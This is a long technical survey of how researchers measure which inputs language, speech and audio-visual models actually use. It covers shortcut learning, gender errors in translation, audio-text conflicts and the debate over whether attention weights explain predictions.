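If errors came from neglecting the evidence in a text, correct answers should draw on that evidence more than wrong ones do. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *METER* with 4,145 short texts, each paired with three multiple-choice questions. For a medical report, the questions are what caused a patient's poor blood flow (causal discovery), what a procedure to open the artery would achieve (intervention), and whether earlier detection would have reduced the damage (counterfactual).

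Accuracy falls from the first type to the third. Without examples in the prompt, Gemini 3 Pro scored 93.5%, 81.9% and 73.1%, compared with 95.8%, 92.8% and 91.0% for people. The much smaller Qwen3-4B scored 87.0%, 53.5% and 43.3%.

Li and colleagues marked the evidence in 500 cases and measured how much Qwen3-4B drew on it when selecting an option. They used a saliency score that combines attention weights with gradients. The table gives the average scores over all layers, first for right answers and then for wrong ones.

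| Question type | Evidence | Rest of the text | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal discovery | 0.169 / 0.125 | 0.095 / 0.126 | 0.251 / 0.216 |
| Intervention | 0.114 / 0.094 | 0.086 / 0.086 | 0.266 / 0.238 |
| Counterfactual | 0.110 / 0.099 | 0.081 / 0.088 | 0.267 / 0.228 |

For causal discovery, as expected, wrong answers draw less on the evidence and more on irrelevant text, and the most common error is choosing a true but irrelevant fact. For the other two types, right answers have evidence scores about 22% and 11% higher than wrong ones, so Li and colleagues go too far in describing reliance on the text as negligible whether the answer is right or wrong. Still, the difference is small, and a low score would not reliably indicate an error on these questions.

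Guessing may explain some of this. Each question has five options, so if Qwen3-4B either knew the answer or guessed at random, about a third of its correct counterfactual answers would be lucky guesses. Those guesses would rely on the evidence no more than its wrong answers do.

The score may also miss indirect use of the evidence, because it measures only the flow from the evidence to the selected option. If the text comes before the question, the question's tokens can take in information from the evidence and pass it on to the option, so the high scores for the question may include information from the text. The model may also draw on general knowledge. Li and colleagues removed cause-and-effect pairs that three large models could identify without the text, but a model can still have learned in training what a medical procedure usually does.

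The models could apparently make more use of the evidence. When Li and colleagues repeated the relevant passages as a separate part of the prompt, accuracy rose by 3 points for causal discovery, 2.5 for intervention and 4.6 for counterfactual questions. However, the repetition also marks which passages matter. Two further tests, one repeating the same amount of irrelevant text and the other marking the evidence without repeating it, would show how much of the gain comes from stronger information flow and how much from the marking.

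## Shortcuts: gender stereotypes in translation and planted cues

A model can give the right answer without using the evidence that should decide it. For example, Spanish has a masculine and a feminine word for "nurse". A translation model that always writes the feminine "la enfermera" will be right whenever the nurse is a woman, even if it ignores the word "she" in the English sentence. This shortcut produces an error only when the nurse is a man.

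### Why ordinary accuracy hides a shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on systematically different data, where the intended rule still works. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures of the same kind, but its accuracy fell to chance when the stars and moons appeared in other places, because it had learned location instead of shape.

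Suppose that $r(x)$ is the answer the intended cue gives for input $x$, and $s(x)$ the answer the shortcut gives. The accuracies of the two rules can differ only on inputs where the answers differ:

$$\left|\,\mathrm{acc}(s) - \mathrm{acc}(r)\,\right| \;\le\; P\big(s(x) \neq r(x)\big)$$

If the cues always agree in the test data, the right-hand side is zero and accuracy cannot distinguish the rules. If stereotype and pronoun agree in 90% of sentences, a translator that ignores the pronoun loses at most 10 percentage points of accuracy, which a tester could easily mistake for ordinary translation errors.

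A shortcut can also stay hidden because its cue is absent from the test data. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) added artificial tokens to some training texts so that the tokens alone determined the label. BERT learned the rule and scored at least 99.7% on texts that could be classified only by using the tokens, while models trained without them scored 50%. Its accuracy on the ordinary test sets fell by at most 0.6 points.

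### Translators that overlook the pronoun

WinoMT, a set of 3,888 English sentences, separates two cues for gender in translation: pronouns and occupational stereotypes. Each sentence mentions two occupations and a pronoun that refers to one of them, and the pronoun goes against that occupation's stereotype about as often as it fits. In *A Tale of Pronouns*, Attanasio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2023) used WinoMT to test Flan-T5 and mT0, two models trained to follow instructions, with 11 and 13 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model gave the occupation the correct gender in Spanish.

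| Person and occupation | Flan-T5 | mT0 |
|---|---|---|
| Man, stereotypically male job | 95.0 | 94.3 |
| Man, stereotypically female job | 80.0 | 86.0 |
| Woman, stereotypically female job | 76.4 | 36.6 |
| Woman, stereotypically male job | 39.5 | 11.5 |

Both models make more errors when a person's gender goes against the stereotype for their job, but stereotypes don't explain all the errors. Even in stereotypically female jobs, mT0 gets the gender right far more often for men than for women. Its main tendency is to use the masculine form regardless of what the sentence contains.

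To find out how much the pronoun contributed, Attanasio and colleagues used integrated gradients. This method moves the input step by step from an empty baseline $b$ to the real word vectors $x$, and averages how sensitive the output $f$ is to each word along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i) \odot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_i} f\!\left(b + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - b)\right)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and the number of steps is $m = 16$. The score is the length of the resulting vector, which is never negative, so a pronoun that pushed the model towards the wrong form would also get a high score.

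When the person was a woman, the pronoun's score was about 14% lower in wrong translations than in right ones. For men, the difference was small and had no consistent direction. (The caption of the table with these figures defines the sign the opposite way, which would reverse the finding. The caption is probably wrong, because the text and the remedy based on it both rely on the pronoun counting for less in errors.) The occupation word's score had no clear relation to errors.

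In 240 of the same paper's sentences, the pronoun is "they", which gives no gender. When Flan-T5 wrote a feminine Spanish form for these, the pronoun's median score was 0.16, compared with 0.09 for masculine forms, and mT0 showed the same pattern. The feminine can't have come from "they", so feminine forms may simply go with higher pronoun scores. Since the right translation for a woman is feminine, some of the 14% could reflect which form the model wrote rather than how well it used the pronoun. Flan-T5 wrote fewer than 20 feminine forms in this test, though, so the comparison is rough.

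### Choosing examples by the pronoun's contribution

Attanasio and colleagues reasoned that Flan-T5 might learn to use the pronoun from correct translations of the kind of sentence where it normally fails to use it. They sampled four of the sentences with the lowest pronoun scores, covering both genders and both kinds of occupation, translated them by hand and put these examples at the start of the prompt.

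| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy, Spanish | Accuracy, German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1% | 67.5% |
| Four random sentences | 68.9% | 67.4% |
| Four with low pronoun scores | 72.2% | 69.8% |

For "The mechanic fixed the problem for the editor and she charged a thousand dollars", Flan-T5 first wrote the masculine "El mecánico", then the feminine "La mecánica" when given four examples chosen by pronoun score. Random examples account for 3.8 of the 7.1 points gained in Spanish, which leaves 3.3 for choosing examples by pronoun score. That 3.3 may be too high, because the other occupation in each example could be translated in three ways, and the comparison uses the best of the three for the chosen examples but a fixed one for the random examples. The significance test resampled the test sentences, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary with four different examples.

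The remedy still takes little effort, and it is one of the few cases where measuring where a model's information comes from led directly to a fix. It didn't work for every model. When the prompt included examples, mT0's German output was mostly empty or in another language.

### Changing only the pronoun

Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, introduced a stricter measure of whether a translation model uses the pronoun. They paired sentences that differ only in "he" or "she", such as "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books" and the same sentence with "he". They counted a pair as correct only if the Italian word for the occupation had the right gender in both translations. A model that relies entirely on stereotype gets half of the individual sentences right but none of the pairs.

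They tested three encoder-decoder translators. A year later, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (*Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, 2026) added three 7-billion-parameter decoder-only models: Llama 2, TowerBase (Llama 2 trained further on translation data) and TowerInstruct (TowerBase tuned to follow translation instructions). For these models, they also replaced the pronoun with "they" and counted how often the model chose the masculine.

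| Model | Single sentences correct | Pairs correct | Masculine with "they" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 42.6% | 6.1% | – |
| NLLB-200 | 57.0% | 30.2% | – |
| mBART | 60.9% | 38.5% | – |
| Llama 2 | 48.9% | 13.1% | 85.3% |
| TowerBase | 47.4% | 12.3% | 85.6% |
| TowerInstruct | 58.6% | 36.7% | 75.2% |

In most pairs, then, the pronoun does not determine the gender, and the larger decoder-only models are no better than the older translation models. None of these is a frontier model, but ChatGPT still made the same kind of error in September 2025, when it translated a housekeeper referred to as "he" with the feminine "la governante".

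The same study gives a reason not to take attention to the pronoun as a sign that the model uses it. In one head of layer 15, the attention weight from the Italian occupation to a feminine pronoun rose from 0.11 in Llama 2 to 0.17 in TowerBase, yet the share of correct pairs fell slightly. That share tripled only in TowerInstruct, where the weight was 0.19. The researchers suggest that translation training taught the model to collect the cue and that instruction tuning taught it to act on it. They call this evidence correlational, and they measured attention only in pairs that the models got right, so the weights don't show what happened in the failures.

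### The speaker's voice

The English sentence "I have become a student" doesn't reveal the speaker's gender, but Italian needs either "diventata" (feminine) or "diventato" (masculine). A speech translation model also receives the speaker's voice as input. In *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) investigated what information such models use to choose the gender. They tested 309 to 453 gendered words per language in Spanish, French and Italian translations of real talks. They compared a standard Transformer with Conformers, whose encoders add convolutions, which mix neighbouring audio frames. All the models were trained on one public dataset, so the researchers could count how often each form occurred in training.

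They considered three possible sources for the choice. One is how often each form of the word appeared in training. The Transformer doesn't choose whichever form was more frequent. When it wrote a feminine form, the masculine form of that word had been more frequent in 86–92% of cases. The training counts include uses that don't refer to the speaker, so they are only a rough guide to what the model learned about speakers.

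The decoder could also favor the masculine by default. To test this, Conti and colleagues replaced the encoder's output with zeros and compared the probabilities of the two forms. Without audio, the Transformer's decoder gave the masculine an average share of 0.74–0.81, higher than its 0.68–0.71 share in the training data. For "become" in their main example, the masculine share was 0.85 without audio, but the feminine share was 0.99 with it.

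That leaves the audio, which they tested with the contrastive method of *The Unheard Alternative*. This method hides patches of the spectrogram and measures the effect on the choice between the two forms. They then hid the highest-scoring 1–20% of the spectrogram to see whether the gender flipped. The table gives ranges over the three languages.

| | Transformer | Conformers |
|---|---|---|
| Feminine words correct | 77–81% | 39–50% |
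| Masculine words correct | 91–94% | 73–77% |
| Correlation with the decoder's preference without audio | 0.38–0.47 | 0.62–0.65 |
| Gender flips when the top audio regions are hidden | 37–47% | 41–45% |
| Flips where "I", "my" or a similar word scores highest | 43–54% | 15–20% |

The Transformer often uses the voice to override its masculine preference, while the Conformers follow theirs more closely and misgender women about half the time or more. The highest scores were at the first two formants, resonances of the vocal tract that identify vowels and also differ on average between men and women. Earlier work had assumed they would be in the pitch range. Pitch may still contribute, since almost every region that flipped a gender included some of the pitch range, but a region covering up to a fifth of the spectrogram would almost certainly include some of it anyway.

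Most surprisingly, Conti and colleagues conclude that the Transformer uses "I" to link "become" to a person whose gender is available, as a text translator should use "she". The word "I" has no gender, but it refers to the speaker and is spoken in the speaker's voice.

The evidence for this is good but covers a limited share of the cases. Words such as "I" were the top source in a confirmed flip for about a fifth of all the gendered words, based on multiplying the two rates in the table for each language. The hidden regions also usually extended beyond "I", so the flips don't show that "I" alone was enough. Hiding a word also removes both the word and the voice, so the Transformer may have lost the information that the sentence was about the speaker and defaulted to the masculine. The results are consistent with this, since hiding audio flipped 52–67% of feminine choices but only 19–25% of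 masculine ones. Replacing the voice on "I" with another person's, but keeping the word, would separate these explanations.

*Voice or Stereotype?* (2026) examines the distinction between gender cues in a speaker's voice and those in the content, for newer models that both process and produce speech.

### Cues planted on purpose

A researcher who plants a shortcut knows exactly what to change when testing for it. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) planted one in the training data for COCONUT, a training method that replaces written reasoning steps with vectors the model feeds back into itself. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on questions that require combining facts. In one version of the training data, each question came with a passage of at least 400 words that described the answer without connecting it to the question. A model could therefore answer by naming the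 passage's subject. They then tested both versions of the model with three kinds of context.

| Context at test time | Trained with passages | Trained without |
|---|---|---|
| Passage about the right answer | Nearly 100% | Just above 60% |
| No passage | 13% | Just above 60% |
| Passage about a wrong answer | Nearly 0% | Just above 60% |

This establishes the shortcut by behaviour alone. No map of sources could make it more certain that the model relied on the passage.

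The experiment doesn't show that COCONUT caused the model to rely on the shortcut. Zhang and colleagues point out that after one round of training, when the model still wrote out its reasoning, only 20% of its errors with misleading passages gave the planted answer. This rose to nearly 100% in the second round, when the latent steps began, but by then the model had also seen the shortcut data twice. Training a model with written reasoning for the same number of rounds would show which change mattered.

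Tracking sources is useful when nobody knows the cue in advance, because you have to guess what to change in a behavioural test, and a ranking of input words can suggest a guess. Bastings and colleagues used their planted tokens to measure how well such rankings work. In BERT, a simple gradient score put the planted tokens at the top with a precision of 87–100%. The precision of integrated gradients, the method behind the pronoun scores, ranged from 10% to 99% depending on its settings and the type of shortcut. Attanasio and colleagues used other models and combined the gradients differently, so these figures don't carry over directly to their results, but they are a reason to use interventions to check any cue that integrated gradients suggests.

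Some shortcuts aren't tied to any position in the input. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues made option C the right answer to about 75% of multiple-choice training questions. On a balanced test set, the model's accuracy fell only slightly, but the share of its wrong answers that were C rose from roughly 30% to about 70%. A preference like this is in the parameters, much like the masculine default, and the model can apply it to any question, so a ranking of the question's words might highlight nothing unusual.

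### The full test on one sentence

Evidence that a model took a shortcut through a particular cue is strongest when three findings coincide:

- The unintended cue contributes a lot to the choice.
- The intended cue contributes little.
- The output changes when only the unintended cue changes.

In the sentence about the mechanic who charged a thousand dollars, the model should use "she" as its gender cue but may be using the stereotype attached to "mechanic". An ordinary contribution score is little help, because "mechanic" has to contribute to "mecánico" to supply its meaning. This may be why Attanasio and colleagues found no link between the occupation's score and errors. The score should instead measure how much each word adds to the gap between "mecánico" and "mecánica", as in the work on verb agreement.

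Suppose that two translators both write "mecánico", and that the contributions below add up to the log-odds of the masculine. The numbers are invented.

| Contribution to the masculine | Translator A | Translator B |
|---|---|---|
| "mechanic" | +1.5 | +0.1 |
| "she" | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Default, whatever the sentence | +0.6 | +2.0 |
| Total | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| Probability of the masculine | 85% | 85% |

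Replacing "she" with "he" changes the pronoun's contribution from −0.4 to +0.4 and raises the probability of the masculine to 92% in both translators. Both also produce the masculine with "she", so they fail the paired test in the same way. Replacing "mechanic" with "nurse" while keeping "she" distinguishes them. If "nurse" contributes −1.2 in translator A, the probability of the masculine drops to 27% and the output becomes "la enfermera". If it contributes −0.1 in translator B, the probability is still 82%.

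Only translator A meets all three conditions. Translator B also makes little use of the pronoun, but it doesn't rely on another word in the sentence instead. The two could also need different fixes. Examples of women in stereotypically male jobs address A's problem directly, while B needs more feminine forms of every kind.

The published results on text don't yet include all three findings for the same sentences. Attanasio and colleagues measured the pronoun's contribution, and the paired test changes the pronoun. The evidence for the stereotype comes from comparing groups of occupations, not from changing only the occupation in a sentence.

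### Whether the model may use the cue

Passing this test shows that a model relied on an unintended cue, but someone has to decide what was intended. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". For example, Bastings and colleagues cite studies of BERT models that largely ignore the text of a film review when it contains a rating such as "7 / 10". Relying on the rating is a shortcut if the task is to judge the writing, but it is sensible if the task is to find out whether the reviewer liked the film.

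Using the speaker's voice to choose gendered forms makes the Transformer more accurate on a benchmark whose labels follow the speakers' own gender identity. But it also means guessing gender from sound, which will misgender people whose voices don't fit the patterns the model has learned. A map showing that the model uses the formants of "I" doesn't settle whether this is a skill or a fault. Conti and colleagues don't advocate inferring gender from the voice, and mention alternatives such as gender-neutral translations or letting speakers specify the forms they want.

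## Models that take sound, images and text: which input decides the answer

Videos of dogs often include barking, so a model that receives both picture and sound can describe the barking correctly from the picture alone. Ordinary videos would not reveal this shortcut. To find out which input the model used, researchers need to know where each input enters the model.

### Sound and pictures as positions

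Most of these models are language models with extra inputs. A vision encoder divides each frame into patches and turns each patch into a vector, and an audio encoder does much the same with pieces of the spectrogram. Small trained networks called adapters then convert these vectors into the form the language model uses for words, so that patches of a picture, moments of sound and pieces of words are all tokens in one sequence. A minute of speech takes up 750–1,500 tokens, according to *Audio Token Attention Is Predictable Before the Language Model Runs* (Park, Li and Qiu, 2026).

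Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model that appears in several of these studies, alternates video and audio tokens within short time windows and places the question after them. An analyst can therefore use attention knockout to block attention from the answer to every video position while leaving the audio accessible. Some visual information may still reach the answer indirectly, because audio tokens can attend to earlier video tokens and the question can attend to both.

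### Sounds that the caption leaves out

Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, tested how a model describes videos when the sound doesn't match the picture. They took 250 clips from AudioCaps, a collection of YouTube videos with human descriptions of the sounds, and made another 250 by swapping in unrelated soundtracks. They asked the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni to describe both the visuals and the audio. Another language model scored each caption against the reference descriptions, and its audio scores agreed well with human ratings (a rank correlation of 0.82).

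The audio score was 60% on the original clips and 23% on the swapped ones. One swapped clip shows a helicopter flying over a city, but its soundtrack has a baby crying and a child speaking. When asked about the sound, the model described a "clear and distinct" helicopter and mentioned the child only as background noise.

To test whether the model represented the missing sounds internally, Selvakumar and colleagues converted the representations at the audio positions into vocabulary items. This method doesn't train a probe, so it can't learn the task from examples. The top items included "drill", "horse" and "keyboard", some of them in Chinese. The table shows the share of reference sounds they recovered this way on swapped clips, alongside the captions' audio score.

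| Model | Readable at audio positions | Audio score of captions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 61.4% | 23% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 75.4% | 22.1% |
| VideoLLaMA 2.1 | 59.9% | 34.1% |

The two columns don't measure quite the same thing. The first counts only how many of the real sounds appear, while the caption score also falls when the model names a sound that isn't there. The right word also has many chances to appear because there are many audio positions. The gap is large enough that some of it is probably real, but it doesn't measure how much information the model lost.

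In Qwen2.5-Omni, the words became readable mainly in the last five layers. That leaves few layers in which attention can carry them to the caption, much as a model can't use a name in the second step of a question if the name appears too late. However, the earlier layers may hold the same information in a form that doesn't translate into words.

### Blocking the picture

Selvakumar and colleagues then blocked the generated text from attending to the audio or the video tokens, in nine neighbouring layers at a time. They asked the model to describe only what it saw or only what it heard. The table gives the approximate largest change in the relevant score, compared with no blocking.

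| Soundtrack | Task | Audio blocked | Video blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Describe the picture | None | −10% |
| Original | Describe the sound | −10% | −10% |
| Swapped | Describe the picture | None | −40% |
| Swapped | Describe the sound | −50% | +50% |

When a video has its original soundtrack, blocking the audio hardly affects the model's description of the sound, because the picture supplies most of it. When the soundtrack is swapped, blocking the video in the deepest layers improves the description by about half. The model must have been able to use the audio, but the picture interfered with it. Blocking the video also improves audio descriptions in VideoLLaMA 2.1 and, to a lesser extent, in MiniCPM-o.

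Selvakumar and colleagues say that the video suppresses the audio, but the experiment doesn't establish how. Blocking the video tokens, like deleting a word, also raises the weights of the remaining tokens, including the audio. The improvement could come from this extra weight, from the loss of misleading content, or from both. Zeroing the video tokens' value vectors instead would help separate these two effects.

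The researchers attribute the bias to training because Qwen2.5-Omni's words about sound resemble those of Qwen2.5-VL, a related model that receives only the picture and the text so far. For 66% of the words describing sounds, Qwen2.5-VL's first choice was the word that Qwen2.5-Omni wrote. But half of the clips had their original soundtrack, and for those clips a guess based on the picture is often right. The figure for only the clips with swapped soundtracks would be better evidence.

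### Does the picture matter in the deepest layers?

Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026), in *From Senses to Decisions*, studied the same 3-billion-parameter model and reached a different conclusion about depth. They used multiple-choice questions about people talking in videos, such as who speaks most quietly. Attention from the answer position to the video rose sharply at layer 31 and stayed high through the last layer. Yet preventing all text positions from attending to video and audio in those layers barely changed accuracy, which went from 42.2% to 42.5%. Most of the attention went to a few video tokens with unusually large vectors, which attract attention as BERT's separator token does.

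Experiments that blocked other routes showed that video and audio information moves into the question's tokens in the middle layers, and from there to the answer in the late layers. After layer 26, the model could run without any audio or video tokens with little change in accuracy.

Suharitdamrong and colleagues suggest that the deep-layer effects in captioning may reflect these attention-grabbing tokens. That could explain the attention weights but doesn't easily explain why the knockouts changed the captions. The task seems a more likely reason. A multiple-choice question lists the options, so the model can compare them with the video while it processes the question and then only has to produce a letter. To write a caption, it needs new details from the input as it generates the text. The multiple-choice clips also had their original sound, so asking multiple-choice questions about the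 swapped clips would show whether the conflict or the format makes the difference.

### Where sound enters the text

*Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models* (Chen, Huang and Lee, 2026) examines which text positions have picked up information from a recording. The models had to name a speaker's gender, emotion or language, or the animal making a sound. Each prompt listed the options and ended with an unfinished sentence such as "The speaker's gender is".

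Chen and colleagues ran each model on the recording and again on silence, then copied the representation at a single text position from the first run into the second. They measured how much of the right answer's probability came back:

$$\mathrm{RR} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{silent}}}{P_{\text{original}} - P_{\text{silent}}}$$

If "female" has a probability of 0.9 with the recording and 0.5 with silence, and patching one position raises it to 0.7, the recovery rate is 0.5.

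Recovery was highest at the last position in all five models. This is partly guaranteed, because the model computes its answer from that position's final representation, so copying it restores the answer completely. Patching the option words had a smaller but more informative effect. In the middle layers, patching an animal's name in the Qwen models, or a language's name in DeSTA and Voxtral, restored part of the answer, so these positions had collected relevant information from the audio before the model reached the end of the prompt.

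Chen and colleagues patched all text positions in one layer at a time and found that the models differ in where recovery rises. It rises gradually in the two DeSTA models and levels off after layer 15. In Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio it stays near zero for most of the network and jumps somewhere between layers 18 and 31, while Voxtral reaches its maximum earlier than the others. A knockout in layer 10 could therefore remove important information from one model and have no effect on another. The study kept only questions that the models answered correctly with the recording and incorrectly with silence, so the results describe only how information moves when the models answer correctly.

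*AudioLens* (Yang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) used similar prompts but blocked only the last position from attending to the audio, so the earlier text positions could still draw on it. Accuracy fell noticeably in most cases, so the information those positions had collected was not enough, and the models also needed direct access to the audio when they answered.

This seems to contradict Suharitdamrong and colleagues, who found that the audio information travels through the question and that blocking the answer position from the audio had no clear effect. The two studies used different models, and Yang and colleagues cut off the audio completely, whereas Suharitdamrong and colleagues blocked it in seven layers at a time. If the last position can collect the same information at several points in the network, blocking seven layers may have no effect.

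Yang and colleagues also found that when a model answered wrongly, the correct attribute was often readable at the last position in some layer before fading in later ones. Some fading was unavoidable because they selected cases where the final layer gives the wrong answer, but the earlier peak suggests that the information was present for several layers. Adding the peak layer's representation again five layers later improved DeSTA2's recognition of animals by a relative 16.3%, more than adding one from a random layer. Accuracy was very low (18.7% on average across prompts), so the gain is probably about three percentage points.

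### When a probe does better than the model

Glazer and colleagues compared the information in Qwen2-Audio's encoder with the model's answers. They trained a probe to tell male from female speakers using 2,000 LibriSpeech recordings, and it was right on 94.6% of 500 others. When they asked Qwen2-Audio for the speaker's gender, it was right 87.8% of the time. They conclude that the model encodes more information than its answers reveal.

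If both figures come from the same 500 recordings, the probe made 27 errors and the model made 61, so the probe was right on at least 34 recordings that the model got wrong. For those recordings, the encoder contained information about gender that the model's answer did not reflect.

This suggests a failure to pass information on, but there are other explanations. The probe had 2,000 labelled examples from the same collection, while Qwen2-Audio had to answer a question in words. The probe also used an average over the whole recording. Its reported accuracy is from layer 25, the best of the encoder's 32 layers, but the language model receives the output of the last layer. If the later encoder layers make voices harder to tell apart, the language model does not get the information in the same form. Even with perfect information, the wording of the question could affect the answer.

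Researchers could apply a probe to the encoder's last layer, the adapter's output and the last text position, using the same misjudged recordings each time, to find where gender stops being readable. They would still need an intervention to show that restoring the gender information at that point corrects the answer.

### Absent, not passed on, or overruled

A wrong answer about a recording can come from three different failures.

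| Failure | Evidence that would identify it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The information is absent | Probes fail, and removing the other inputs doesn't help | A better encoder or recording |
| It is present but not passed on | The encoder has it, the answer position doesn't, and supplying it there corrects the answer | A better adapter, or training the model to use what the encoder provides |
| It is passed on but overruled | Removing the competing input corrects the answer | Training on conflicting inputs, or a change in how the model weighs them |

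Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text Following*, tested how models answer when the text contradicts the sound. In one example, an alarm sounds continuously, but the prompt contains the sentence "The sound is not constant". They asked five models whether the sound was constant, then removed the false sentence and asked again.

Averaged over four kinds of question, the models gave the answer supported by the audio in 18.0% of cases with the false text and 76.6% without it. In 64.1% of cases, adding the text switched the models' preference from the audio's answer to the text's, which is consistent with the text overriding the audio. In the 23.4% of cases where the models were wrong even without the text, the information was either absent or not passed on, and this test doesn't distinguish between the two.

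Copying the answer position's representation from the run without the text corrected 81% of a selected set of flipped cases. Copying the audio positions' representations corrected none. If the audio always came first, as in the example, this was inevitable, because the decoder's mask keeps audio positions from drawing on later text and their representations are therefore identical in both runs. More convincing evidence is that a probe could still read the audio's answer from Qwen2-Audio's late representations about 89% of the time with the false text present, though Gao and colleagues report this for only one task.

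*When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (Billa, 2026) tested models on speech that conflicted with a written text. When told to trust the audio, GPT-4o followed the text in 23.2% of cases, but in only 0.9% when a transcript replaced the recording. Making models transcribe the speech first increased their reliance on the text by 14%, while describing the text as deliberately corrupted reduced it by 80%. Mishearing therefore seems unlikely to be the main reason models follow the text. GPT-4o has since had several successors, so its rates describe an older model.

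Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins the Conflict?*, disabled the components that mattered most for text in two open models. The share of answers following the audio rose from 44% to 85% in Qwen2-Audio, for conflicts about numbers, and from 18% to 95% in Ultravox. Their proposed repair is a gentler intervention that applies the back-patching used on two-step questions to the audio representations. It raised the average share from 35% to 46%. Guessing between the two options would give 50%, so this increase alone doesn't show that the models made better use of the audio.

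*One Waveform, Two Stories* (2026) cautions that findings about separate inputs may not apply to conflicts within one recording, such as cheerful words spoken in a sad voice.

Gao and colleagues' repair shows why the diagnosis matters. It runs the model with and without the text, then moves the next-word scores towards those from the run without it. On a 0–100 measure of how many conflicts it corrects without much harm to other answers, the repair scored 60.4 for Qwen2-Audio when speech contradicted a transcript, but only 2.9 when the conflict was about a speaker's emotion. Across the five models, answers given without the text were right 96.5% of the time on the speech questions and 48.9% on the emotion questions. Removing the competing text can't help much when the model doesn't answer reliably from the audio alone.

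## What this kind of explanation cannot show

A measurement of where an output's information came from can be wrong, and even a correct one can leave most of the output unexplained. Researchers have argued for years about whether these measurements are correct, mainly in the case of attention weights.

### Different weights, same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights show why a model made a prediction. Their main models were LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word and keeps a hidden state for each word. These LSTMs read the text in both directions. A single attention step then took a weighted average of the hidden states, which the model used to decide, for example, whether a film review was positive. If the weights explain the decision, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance,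 and different weights should lead to different decisions.

Neither held consistently. The weights' average rank correlation with gradients, or with the effect of deleting each word, ranged from 0.05 to 0.47 across tasks. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a network that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to 0.48–0.84. They suspect that the correlation was lower with the LSTM because each of its hidden states can contain information from all the other words. If so, a weight on the state at "waste" is not a weight on that word alone.

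For each text, "Attention Is Not Explanation" also searched for the attention weights that differed most from the model's own while changing the prediction by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one negative review, the model's own weights were highest on "waste", but a replacement set that was highest on "was" gave the same prediction. Such replacements existed for many texts. Hospital notes of patients with diabetes were an exception. In these notes a few words decide the answer, and changing the weights did change the prediction.

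Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this search was too free. An average review in one of the datasets has 179 tokens, and the classifier reduces them all to one number. If the hidden states at two words push the decision equally hard, moving weight from one to the other changes nothing. But the model computes its weights with trained parameters, and nobody had shown that any model would produce the replacements. They ran four tests of their own:

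- They fixed all weights to be equal, to see whether the task needs attention at all.
- They trained the same model from eight random seeds, to see how much the weights vary without interference.
- They trained an adversary, a complete second model that imitates the first one's predictions $\hat y_b$ while moving its weights $\alpha_a$ away from the original $\alpha_b$.
- They used the weights from each model to guide a simpler network that sees one word at a time.

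The adversary minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where the first term measures the difference in predictions, the second the difference in weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second counts. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. These adversaries' weights differ from the originals by 0.58–0.65 on a scale that ends at 0.69.

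| Task | Learned weights | Equal weights | Adversary | Word-only network, learned weights | Word-only network, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.690 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.938 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.815 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Full reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

As Wiegreffe and Pinter stress, their adversary cannot move the weights as far as the text-by-text search could while changing the predictions as little. On full reviews, though, it still moved them most of the way and lost no accuracy. On two other tasks, sorting news articles and newsgroup posts, equal weights did almost as well as learned ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped those tasks because a model that doesn't need attention can't settle the dispute.

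The results from the word-only network support them better. The original weights help it in all four tasks, so training has directed them towards informative words. The adversary's weights mostly don't help. However, this test doesn't measure faithfulness. An adversary could carry the information from "waste" into the hidden state at "was" and then attend to "was". Its weights would correctly show which state it used, but they would be useless to a network that receives only the word "was".

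Later work complicated both sides. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) objects that an adversary trained to repeat the original model's mistakes tends to learn similar attention, which makes alternatives harder to find. By contrast, *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the trained adversary failed to produce different weights on question answering and inference tasks.

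Wiegreffe and Pinter accept the weak correlations and confirm that alternative weights exist for some tasks, so a heat map of weights isn't proof that the highlighted words caused the decision. But trained weights aren't arbitrary, and how replaceable they are depends on the task. None of these 2019 results comes from a Transformer, which has many layers of attention and so more places where a weight can be misleading.

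### Weight on an empty token

In many Transformer heads, most of the attention weight goes to the first token of the input, whatever that token is. Xiao, Tian and colleagues called such tokens attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2024). Like BERT's separator token, a sink receives attention weight when a head has no useful information to collect, and its value vector is usually small, so it adds little to the head's output. In a decoder, every position can attend to the first token, so it can be a sink for all of them.

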